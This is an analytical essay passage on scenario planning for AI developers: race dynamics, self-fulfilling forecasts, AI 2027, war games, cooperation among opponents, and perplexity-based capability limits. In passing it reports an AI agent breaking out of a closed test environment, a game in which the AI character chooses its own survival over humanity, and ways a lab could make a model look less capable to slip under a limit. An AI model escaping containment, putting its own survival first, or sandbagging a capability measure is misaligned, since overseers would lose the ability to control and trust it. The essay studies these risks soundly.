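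Wack wanted managers to settle their outlook before they chose a strategy. This order works if the outlook stays the same whichever strategy they choose. Suppose planners describe several possible worlds, w, and give each a probability, p(w). Managers then compare actions, a, by averaging the results of each one across the worlds:

expected result of a = sum over all worlds of p(w) × result of a in w

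Shell's planners generally avoided such probabilities, but they relied on the same assumption. Saudi Arabia had the same reasons to hold back oil whether or not Shell built another refinery. An AI developer needs a different probability, p(w given a), which is the chance of a world if the developer takes that action:

expected result of a = sum over all worlds of p(w given a) × result of a in w

Here "given a" means "as a result of a". People who carry umbrellas get rained on more often than people who don't, but leaving an umbrella at home doesn't prevent rain.

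A student who uses p(w) where he needs p(w given a) can wrongly conclude that he should never revise. He reasons that he would rather spend tonight in the pub whether he is going to pass or fail tomorrow's exam, but he ignores that revising would change his chance of passing.

Regret tables can mislead in the same way, because they compare actions within one world at a time. Suppose a developer can either slow down so that its safeguards keep up or push ahead at full speed. Pushing ahead adds 10 to its payoff, while a jump that arrives before anyone is prepared subtracts 100.

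| Strategy | Unprepared jump | No unprepared jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | −100 | 0 |
| Push | −90 | +10 |

Pushing is better by 10 in both columns, so its regret is always zero. A board that relied on this table would push even if pushing doubled the chance of the jump. Alder's table for deciding when to prepare was safer, because ordering security hardware changes how much damage a jump does but has little effect on whether one happens. That table would have misled the board if one of the strategies had been to train a bigger model.

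### Two developers

Now suppose there are two developers, and each can pace or push. The chance of an unprepared jump is 10 per cent if both pace, 25 per cent if only one pushes and 40 per cent if both push. Each loses 100 if the jump happens, whoever causes it, and pushing still earns 10. All these figures are invented.

Planners at one company look at the industry, see both companies pushing, and report a 40 per cent chance of a jump. If their managers take that figure as given, pacing loses 40 on average and pushing loses 30, so they push. But 15 of the 40 percentage points come from their own company. Once they count this effect, the average results look different:

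| Strategy | Rival paces | Rival pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | −10 | −25 |
| Push | −15 | −30 |

Pushing earns 10 but adds 15 percentage points to the chance of losing 100, an average loss of 15, so pacing is better by 5 whatever the rival does. The managers could have worked this out without trusting their rival or knowing its plans. They went wrong by including their own behaviour in the forecast and then treating the forecast as a fact about the outside world. Experience may not correct this mistake, because if both companies make it, the chance of a jump really is 40 per cent and the planners' forecast was accurate.

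If pushing earns 20 instead of 10, the problem changes:

| Strategy | Rival paces | Rival pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | −10 | −25 |
| Push | −5 | −20 |

Pushing is now better by 5 whatever the rival does, even for a company that counts its own effect correctly. So both push, and each loses 20 on average instead of the 10 it would have lost if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better forecasting doesn't solve it, because neither company has made a mistake. They need some way to rely on each other's restraint, such as shared limits.

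A developer can therefore correct the framing error on its own, but it needs its rival's help to solve the coordination problem. In this example, the dividing line between the two is a gain of 15 from pushing. If pushing earned more than 30, both companies would be better off with both pushing, so they would have no reason to agree to slow down. Pushing would still be unsafe for everyone else. If a jump also cost the public 1,000, one company's decision to push would cost the public 150 on average.

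The number of developers also matters. Suppose there are ten, and each one that pushes adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a jump, which still runs from 10 to 40 per cent. A developer that pushes raises its own average loss by only 3 and gains 10, so all ten push. Each then loses 30 on average, compared with 10 if they had all paced. This coordination problem did not arise with two developers, because a gain of 10 was too small to justify pushing.

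### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A company can also affect the future by publishing what it expects. The sociologist Robert Merton described how this can happen in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his best-known example, a false rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors who believe it rush to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, the bank fails. Merton also gave the example of two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each builds up its weapons in response to the other, until the expectation of war helps to cause one.

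Other forecasts are self-defeating. If drivers hear on the radio that a bridge will have long delays, they take another route and the bridge stays clear. A warning about AI might work the same way, because the people who give it usually hope that somebody will act on it and prove them wrong.

A public forecast can, in principle, be accurate even when people react to it, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Suppose drivers react to radio forecasts so that the delay on a bridge, in minutes, is always 50 minus the predicted delay. A forecast of 40 minutes produces a delay of 10, but a forecast of 25 comes true. An accurate forecast always exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds smoothly to the prediction. To find it, the forecaster has to predict how people will react, which is much harder with a handful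 of AI companies than with drivers on a bridge that has the same traffic every morning.

Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if the companies believed it. The two developers would be in this position if pushing earned 10 when the rival paces but 20 when the rival pushes, because a company that holds back against a fast rival loses customers for good. Each company would then do best by matching its rival, so it would push if it thought its rival was more likely than not to push. A report that raised a company's estimate of that chance from 40 to 60 per cent would therefore change the company's decision, even if the technology had not changed. "There will be a race" and "there will be no race" would each be accurate if the companies believed it, so accuracy would give no reason to prefer either forecast.

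Self-fulfilling forecasts can be useful. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning baseline, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their spending. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep pace. Shared expectations about AI could similarly help safety researchers and regulators prepare in time. But the fear of falling behind also drives companies to race. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI laboratories share social circles and incentives, so they may all make the same mistake.

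### AI 2027 and the race

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's authors, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The American government brings the leading companies into an arrangement like the one it has with defence contractors. China steals the best American model and almost keeps up, and an arms race follows. The scenario has two endings, called "Race" and "Slowdown".

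Critics say such scenarios intensify the race they describe. An American official who reads that China will steal the leading model and keep pace may conclude that the United States has to go faster, and an investor may conclude that the winner will own the most valuable technology in history. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a LessWrong post, contains a related critique along with replies to it. The critic suspects that Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, kept most of OpenAI's assumptions even though he left the company over safety. The critic also thinks that stories about imminent superintelligence make good pitches to investors, and that well-meaning people can be too immersed in these stories to notice.

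The authors anticipated part of this. In a footnote, they deny mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and write, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that Kokotajlo has consistently described the scenario as one possible future, not a prophecy. There is no good reason to doubt their intentions, but the charge is about effects, and Merton's depositors brought down their bank without wanting it to fail.

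There is little evidence about the effects of *AI 2027*. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race, Vance replied that he didn't know. His answer doesn't show whether the scenario made him more cautious, more competitive or neither. Readers in China may have encountered a different story, because an article on two large Chinese platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline of *AI 2027* that left out everything related to China. Even if a scenario can start a race by convincing each side that the other is racing, this version was unlikely to do so.

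The companies were also competing hard before April 2025, and they had much stronger reasons to do so than a think-tank's scenario. *AI 2027* could plausibly have sped them up or slowed them down a little, but nobody has shown either.

If *AI 2027* proved accurate, that would not show whether it had predicted events or helped to cause them, because a self-fulfilling forecast also comes true. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's speed. In it, Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. One minor reason was that some researchers he respects at AI companies kept saying that automated AI research was coming soon. Some of those researchers have presumably read *AI 2027*. If Kokotajlo made them more confident, and they then made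 him more confident, both would feel better informed without having learned anything about AI.

The AI Futures Project has also made a forecast that its own success would undermine. In a round-up of responses, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, it stands by its prediction that only 4 per cent of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. It made the prediction to describe how the public would react to AI that can hack on its own. The more people the project's warning alarms, the more likely the 4 per cent figure is to be too low.

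MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario highly but raises a better objection, that "Race" is the only realistic ending because "Slowdown" contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Shell's planners dropped their "three miracles" scenario for the same kind of reason, and they were right to, because Shell could not perform the miracles. AI developers and governments might be able to bring about some of the miracles in "Slowdown", such as agreeing on limits and checking that everyone keeps to them. If planners drop a scenario because it needs an unlikely agreement, the companies that could have reached that agreement may never try.

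The group has since worked on that future in its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. A reader who finds the plan credible might help to bring it about, and the group would presumably welcome this self-fulfilling effect.

### Shell was no bystander

Shell also tried hard to influence its surroundings, so the contrast with AI developers can be overstated. Turnbull uses the national archives to trace the company's contacts with the British government. In the autumn of 1971, Sir David Barran of Shell and Victor Rothschild warned the prime minister, Edward Heath, of a major world energy crisis ten to twenty-five years away. Rothschild, who had recently retired as Shell's research director, ran the government's own think-tank, the Central Policy Review Staff. Several of its members had worked for Shell or were on loan from the company.

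A report the think-tank completed in May 1973 included three oil scenarios of its own, called "EASY", "SCARCE" and "CRISIS". The "CRISIS" scenario put oil at $9 a barrel, closer to the price that followed than the $6.15 in Shell's scenario book.

Turnbull argues that Shell's warnings were partly self-interested. The company feared that governments would react to a shortage by nationalising oil or regulating it heavily, and it wanted them to encourage energy saving instead. Shell's customers would then buy less oil, but a country that needed less would be harder for exporters to pressure, and its government would have less reason to take over Shell's business.

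The warnings had little effect before the crisis. The Treasury and the trade department thought oil prices would probably fall. Heath set aside a briefing by Rothschild because he worried its pessimism would confuse ministers. In December 1973, with the crisis under way, Jimmy Davidson of Shell presented the company's suggestions to officials. He recalled that William Armstrong, the head of the civil service, slept through most of the talk.

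Similar talks led Wack and his colleagues to rule out early action by governments. The planners showed officials what a disruption would do to inflation and the balance of payments, but Wack admitted that his team had not yet learned how to change governments' mental models. So they treated government behaviour as given partly because they had tried and failed to change it, which is a much better reason than habit.

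In *Ghost in a Shell*, Jenny Andersson argues more broadly that Shell used scenarios to shape what people expected from oil. OPEC and the environmental movement both described oil as a limited resource, and Shell wanted to offer a future of innovation and growth instead. The scenarios also drew attention to divisions within OPEC. Shell's planners had sorted the exporters by reserves and need for income to work out why they would hold back oil. Andersson argues that between 1971 and 1974 the planners came to see these differences as something Shell could exploit, by splitting the interests of Middle Eastern and African producers.

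By the mid-1980s, Andersson writes, the planners had changed their approach and wanted managers in the Gulf's national oil companies to help write scenarios about a market in which everyone had a stake. Shell used similar methods on its critics. In a 1979 planning document on public resistance to large industrial projects, the planners recommended involving local people early so that they would feel they were "creating their own future".

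Andersson has good evidence of what Shell's planners wanted, but less evidence that they got it. OPEC did not break up, and oil prices rose steeply again in 1979. Shell probably affected the oil market more by drilling than by writing scenarios. In 1971, for example, Shell and Esso discovered the Brent field in the North Sea. Production outside OPEC, by Shell and many other companies, later weakened the cartel.

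So Shell also helped to make the future it forecast, and AI developers differ from it in degree, though by a lot. Shell could influence the shortage only through ministers, voters and exporters, over years, whereas a frontier developer can cause the capability jump in its scenario through an ordinary business decision to train a particular model in a particular month.

### Six weeks and three days

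The opposite objection is that a single AI developer controls very little. If its rivals would soon train a similar model anyway, the developer may be nearly right to treat the future as given.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects that attitude in principle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, which is the reason for using p(w given a). He also acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's strategy. He thinks a leading company has more power to pull its rivals towards safer practices, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

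Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

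Forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought the six-week delay would change little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in their model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which they consider a slight underestimate. The main reason seems to be that Anthropic's staff can continue finding better methods and testing them on smaller models, then use what they have learned when the large run begins.

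The estimate measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared Anthropic will be, which is what the delay was meant to improve. Suppose the next model would have finished training three weeks before the new security was ready. A six-week delay would close that gap, even if the industry reached dangerous capabilities only two days later. It would not make a rival's unprotected model any safer. The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's other measures. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to alignment and safety.

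A date is also a poor measure of how others respond to the delay. Rivals might slow down because Anthropic has made it easier, or speed up because they see a chance to overtake it. Legislators might take its warnings more seriously now that it has given something up to act on them. Lifland clearly thinks such reactions matter, because he and his colleagues want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. A pause could be worthwhile as a signal even if it gained little time by itself.

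Under the same model, a developer's influence seems to depend heavily on what it delays. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that such a rule, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The two-week wait therefore has several times the effect of a six-week delay, because it applies repeatedly to the process that speeds up research.

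Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates the effect at about two months for automated research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

If the estimates are roughly right, Anthropic resembles one of the ten developers more than one of the two. It can do a lot about the safety of its own models, but much less alone about the pace of the field. That is a good reason to seek agreements and laws, but a weak reason for a developer to go faster in the meantime, because if six weeks of caution postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, they probably don't postpone new medicines by much more.

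### What belongs in the environment

A developer needs to know which parts of its future it can change. The table ranks four uncertainties by how much influence the developer has over them.

| Uncertainty | The developer's influence | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training and release | Almost complete | As a strategy, never as part of a scenario |
| Rivals' pace | Considerable but indirect | As a reaction to what the developer does |
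| Government response | Some, often slow | As a reaction, with wide uncertainty |
| What algorithms make possible | Very little | As given, in the way Shell treated geology |

An AI developer can easily treat its own plans as outside events. If Alder's planners write in a scenario that "a model with dangerous hacking skills appears in month 3", they should add that it appears because Alder finishes training it. Managers can then discuss whether to finish the training.

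A developer influences its rivals through what it releases, publishes and promises. When it shows that something is possible, other companies know the effort is worthwhile. Its good practices can spread too. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practices after a few such conversations. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for staff.

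Governments rank lower because, as Shell discovered, they have many other concerns. This could change quickly if a government came to depend on one company's models.

Algorithms come last because a developer cannot choose which methods work. But its research and publications can bring a discovery forward. If the whole field would find a method within a year, a company that finds it now has changed the date and perhaps who gets it first. In a fast-moving field, timing and order can matter most, so a developer has some influence even over this uncertainty.

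Planners were listing such things as outside forces before AI. Fosbrook describes a 1969 project in which Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute urged companies to understand their "corporate environment", made up of changing technological, economic, social, cultural and political forces. This is useful advice for a company that buys its technology. But an AI developer that follows it may list rapid progress as an outside force and plan a faster training schedule in response. Its rivals will see the new schedule and add it to their own lists. Each developer then plans how to cope with the race rather than how to stop it.

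Calling a choice part of the environment can also excuse it. Each of the ten developers can truthfully say that it adds only 3 percentage points to a 40 per cent chance of a jump, and that if it alone stopped, the chance would still be 37 per cent. Together, they add 30 of the 40 points. Shell's planners argued similarly about climate change. *Ghost in a Shell* quotes a confidential report from 1988 in which they accepted that the industry had a part to play but called the issues "ones that only governments can tackle". That was partly true, since no oil company could have stopped global warming alone. But Shell also worked hard to influence governments, so it could not fairly disclaim responsibility for what they did.

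The same difficulty arises with China. Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks a pause could help bring about an international agreement. Amodei's objection would be strong if Chinese developers would continue at full speed whatever American companies did. But if they would slow down in return, part of the risk he cites would depend on whether American companies kept going. Nobody knows how Chinese developers would respond, but a company that relies on one answer should at least write it down as an assumption, so that it can notice evidence against it.

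Alder's planners could check each outside force on their list by asking how that force would change if the company did the opposite of what it intends. Suppose the head of research has listed "pressure to release early", and the team finds that the pressure comes from customers who expect the model in month 10 because Alder told them it would be ready then.

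## Planning methods for an organisation that shapes its own future

Alder's planners can stop listing the pressure to release early as an outside force, but their plan still has to account for it. Shell's method works well for things a company cannot change, but it is less useful when rivals, customers and governments respond to what the company does.

### Separating the setting from the players

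Fred Emery and Eric Trist, social scientists at the Tavistock Institute in London, worked on this problem in *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments* (1965). They pointed out that managers usually watch what happens inside the organisation, how it affects the outside world and how the outside world affects it, but tend to miss the links between outside parties.

One of their examples was a British company that dominated the market for a canned vegetable and built an automated factory to make more of it. Meanwhile the end of controls on tinplate let small canners into the business, frozen food became popular, and large shops began to sell goods under their own names. Together these changes destroyed the market the company had built the factory for, though none of them was aimed at the company.

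Emery and Trist called an environment turbulent when the links between its parts, along with the actions of large organisations, keep changing the conditions in which everyone competes. They doubted that any organisation, however large, could cope with turbulence alone.

Rafael Ramírez and Angela Wilkinson use a related distinction in *Strategic Reframing* (2016), their book on the scenario method taught at Oxford. An organisation's transactional environment consists of the actors it deals with and can influence, such as customers, suppliers, rivals and regulators. Its contextual environment is everything that affects those actors but is beyond the organisation's influence. For a fishing skipper, the other skippers selling at the same harbour are part of the transactional environment, and the weather is part of the contextual environment.

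In the Oxford approach, planners write scenarios only about the contextual environment. Managers then ask how each actor would behave in each scenario and respond to the organisation's moves.

Alder could use this to improve its plan for giving defenders a head start. It can't choose how hard a new ability is to copy once people know it is possible, so that difficulty belongs in the scenarios. Copying might take a rival eight weeks in one scenario and thirty in another. When the rival starts work depends partly on when it hears about Alder's model, so the start date belongs with the players.

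Suppose again that software maintainers have 400 flaws to repair and can repair 40 a week, so they need ten weeks. If Alder announces the programme on the first day and the rival starts copying it at once, the rival finishes after eight weeks in the first scenario, with 80 flaws still open. In the second, the maintainers finish twenty weeks before the rival. Two weeks of secrecy would therefore be valuable only if copying is quick, which gives Alder's managers a reason to find out how fast the rival can copy before they announce the programme.

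When there are only a few players with a few obvious moves, planners can calculate how each will react. Smit and Moraitis's method combines scenarios, real options and game theory. According to Chermack and colleagues, its steps are to set the scope, name the players, list trends and uncertainties, solve the game and then stress-test the assumptions. But planners have to list every player's options beforehand, and a rival may think of one they missed.

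The Oxford distinction also depends on which company is planning. The price of AI chips is contextual for a start-up but transactional for a company that buys a large share of them. Alder cannot influence the pace of the whole industry alone, but it might do so with four other companies. If Alder's planners treat as transactional only what Alder can influence alone, they will leave out the moves that need several companies to act together. Managers also help to decide what counts as contextual, so they can still avoid an awkward choice by classing it that way.

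### Letting the players surprise each other

In a tabletop exercise, participants play the actors in a crisis while a facilitator decides what their moves lead to. Nobody scripts how the crisis unfolds, so a player can do something the planners hadn't thought of.

The best-documented exercise about AI is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of role-playing sessions that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

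A typical game has eight to twelve players in four teams. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In each turn, a team picks two policy actions, which can be anything the players come up with, and decides where to direct its AI research. Teams commit before they know what the others have chosen, and they can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice, taking account of each team's budget and its scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power.

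The teams advance through four levels of technology by doing research. The top level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New AI products cause problems along the way, which players can deal with or ignore. When a team deploys a top-level system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

Several teams often reach that point on the final turn. Each team then rolls separately to determine whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, for example, three systems would all be safe only 51 per cent of the time.

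Gruetzemacher and colleagues found similar patterns across the games. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their research into making AI more capable and hurried to add safety measures at the end. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it deploying its system. Governments mostly reacted to problems that AI had already caused.

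Teams rarely agreed to slow down. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or try to cheat, and usually at least one tried to cheat.

Most strikingly, no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The players had heard of the danger. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of them were working in or training for AI development or governance.

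The rules probably explain some of this. Teams have victory conditions to meet, and they gain nothing by waiting if the game is about to end. Managers of a real company expect it to exist next year and would have to live with the result. Some games did go well, typically when players stopped before the most advanced systems existed and used the time to check that those systems would be safe. The facilitators thought this outcome was perhaps less realistic.

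The game's designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously. That faster pace turned out to be closer to what happened than their own estimates were.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, supplied the observations and co-wrote the paper. They also shared lessons with each other along the way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent observers. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism movement events, where attendees tend to worry about AI. The facilitators believe that players' views changed a lot, but this is an impression from talking to players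 afterwards.

For these reasons, a developer should not read the results as probabilities. If a rival launches early in eight games out of ten, there isn't necessarily an 80 per cent chance that a real rival would. The result is still a reason to do more work on any plan that fails whenever a rival launches early.

The AI Futures Project runs a similar exercise based on its scenario *AI 2027*. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, Steven Adler describes a game with about a dozen players. One played the American president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice at the start to determine its values. His AI would choose its own survival over the good of humanity, though it wasn't evil. Adler notes that a real superintelligence would probably make better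 plans than he did.

In this exercise, AI improves at the speed set out in *AI 2027*, so the players start with a timetable that real developers would help set, though they can still disrupt it. One player reports that the humans won easily when an unusually alarmed and competent American government led an international pause. In another game, China was the alarmed and competent one, and the AIs won easily. These are only two games, but they suggest that the result depends heavily on which government the designers make alarmed and competent.

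Staff of AI companies have taken part in such games. Four of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising were for AI companies, two in 2021 and one each in 2022 and 2023. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not name the companies, say how senior the players were or report whether any company changed a plan afterwards. Adler had worked on safety at OpenAI but left before he played. There is much less evidence that the people who would decide how to respond to a capability jump have practised doing so.

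Alder could fix that with a one-day game in which its five heads play the company's rivals and two governments, and someone else runs Alder. Before and after the game, each head would write down what Alder should do if the model crossed the threshold early. Phadnis and his colleagues used the same comparison in their experiments on investment decisions. It would show whether the game had changed anyone's mind, but not whether the new opinion was better.

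### Writing the future with opponents

In South Africa in 1991 and 1992, real opponents wrote scenarios together, unlike players in a tabletop exercise, who only pretend to be rivals. The government had legalised the African National Congress (ANC) in 1990, and the parties were negotiating over what would replace apartheid. Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, brought together 22 people from the ANC and other political groups, trade unions, universities and business. They met at Mont Fleur, a conference centre outside Cape Town. Adam Kahane, who worked on scenarios at Shell, led the discussions.

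Kahane asked the participants to talk about what might happen and leave aside what they wanted to happen. A participant who disliked a story could ask why something in it happened or what came next, but couldn't reject it for being unwelcome. The group started with about thirty stories and ended with four:

- In "Ostrich", the white government avoids a real settlement.
- In "Lame Duck", a weak transitional government drags on and satisfies nobody.
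- In "Icarus", a popular new government spends far more than the country can afford, and the economy crashes.
- In "Flight of the Flamingos", the country improves slowly, with everyone rising together.

Van der Heijden's example of a company deciding whether to leave South Africa used the names of the first and last Mont Fleur scenarios, "Ostrich" and "Flight of the Flamingos". "Icarus" was the most unusual scenario because people on the left helped write a warning about a policy that many of their own supporters wanted. The same warning from a bank would have been easy to dismiss.

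Two Mont Fleur participants later ran economic policy institutions: Trevor Manuel became finance minister and Tito Mboweni became governor of the central bank. In 1996 the ANC government adopted a policy of tight budgets, roughly what a reader of "Icarus" would have recommended. Manuel later said there was a connection between Mont Fleur and this policy, though not a straight line.

This is better evidence than most scenario exercises have, because a participant who later made the decision says the scenarios influenced him. But the ANC had many other reasons to become more cautious about spending, so nobody can say what Manuel would have done without Mont Fleur. The Soviet Union had collapsed, foreign lenders and investors were pressing for restraint, and South African businesses had been presenting their own scenarios.

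Whether Mont Fleur's influence was good is also debatable. Patrick Bond's *Elite Transition* (2000) treats scenario exercises of this period as one of the ways powerful people narrowed the debate about economic policy. If Bond is right, Mont Fleur worked, but some of the people who most needed a different policy took no part in it.

Kahane turned the experience into a general method in *Transformative Scenario Planning* (2012). Organisers bring together people from across the whole problem, who then study what is happening, write stories about what could happen, work out what they can and must do, and act. He recommends it when people find their situation unacceptable but cannot change it alone or with only their friends. A similar project in Colombia in 1996 and 1997 included guerrilla leaders, who joined by telephone. The violence continued for years. Juan Manuel Santos, who had helped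 set up the project, became president and made peace with the largest guerrilla group in 2016. He gave the project some of the credit, but after almost twenty years it is very hard to tell how much it deserved.

AI developers could borrow the idea behind "Icarus" and each write a scenario in which their own strategy fails, since each company knows better than its critics where its strategy is weak. OpenAI's staff might describe a world in which the company learned too little from gradual releases before a sudden jump in capabilities. Anthropic's might describe one in which staying at the front to encourage safer practices mostly made everyone go faster.

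Competition law would make this harder for companies than it was for politicians. American and European law both restrict agreements between competitors that limit competition. Rivals can usually discuss published scenarios without much risk. Swapping launch dates or prices is far riskier, and agreeing to delay a product is riskier still.

Good intentions do not always excuse agreements that limit competition. An American engineers' society stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. In the late 1990s, European regulators allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. But in 2021 they fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

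An agreement to hold back a dangerous model would make the product safer, like the European washing-machine agreement, but it would also restrain technical development, like the European carmakers' agreement. Developers would be wise to ask the authorities first, or to have a government call the meeting. They could also give their schedules to an independent body that tells them only whether two dangerous models are likely to arrive in the same quarter.

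Even where sharing is legal, it can help a company's competitors. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on his decision to publish figures about the company's progress. Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared standards was more urgent. Companies most want to hide facts about the models they are training now, which would be the most useful facts for a joint scenario.

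### Agreeing on limits

Writing scenarios together may change what rival companies want to do, but each can still defect. A mutual commitment is meant to change their incentives. At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed one in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. They also praise competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, so the limits would have to restrain it without ending it.

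Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. They say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a closed test environment, and that the pause set the company back against its rivals.

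OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece. Researchers look at the probability it gave to the piece that really came next, and calculate:

loss = average of −log(probability given to the piece that came next)

perplexity = e^loss, if the logarithm is a natural one

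A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure as somebody guessing a coin toss, and a lower perplexity is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, so a small change in perplexity can accompany a large change in what models can do.

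Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has held up well while many other tests have become obsolete. A numerical limit is also harder to dispute than a promise to stop when AI becomes dangerous.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The biggest is that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models improve by earning rewards for good results. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Lorica adds that o3, also with roughly the same loss, scores 149.

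The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about nineteen months of progress at the earlier pace of Anthropic's best models, which was about 13.6 points a year. A limit on loss would have missed this gain entirely. Such a limit would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

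Developers might also cheat, because this limit, unlike most tests, would give them a reason to make their models look bad. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly wherever a Z came up, so its perplexity would make it look less capable than it is.

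Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the figures aren't comparable. A model may have a lower loss because it is better or because its company's programmers write more predictable code. Some of any text is impossible to predict, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows what the minimum is. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 covers half the remaining distance if the minimum is 0.70, but only a sixth if it is 0.50.

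Pachocki had raised several of these problems himself, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the objections apply most strongly to a simpler rule than his. Larsen and colleagues think even the simpler rule would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing down, and that perplexity could be part of a better system.

A better measure would still leave the hardest part undone. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. A promise restrains a company only if breaking it is likely to cost more than it gains:

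chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

The two developers each did better by 5 if they pushed ahead, whatever the other did. A penalty of 20 would deter them if the chance of being caught were above 25 per cent. If the only penalty were bad publicity, equivalent to a loss of 4, even certain detection would not deter them. In Intelligence Rising, too, how easily players could cheat on a treaty depended on how much effort they had put into checking compliance.

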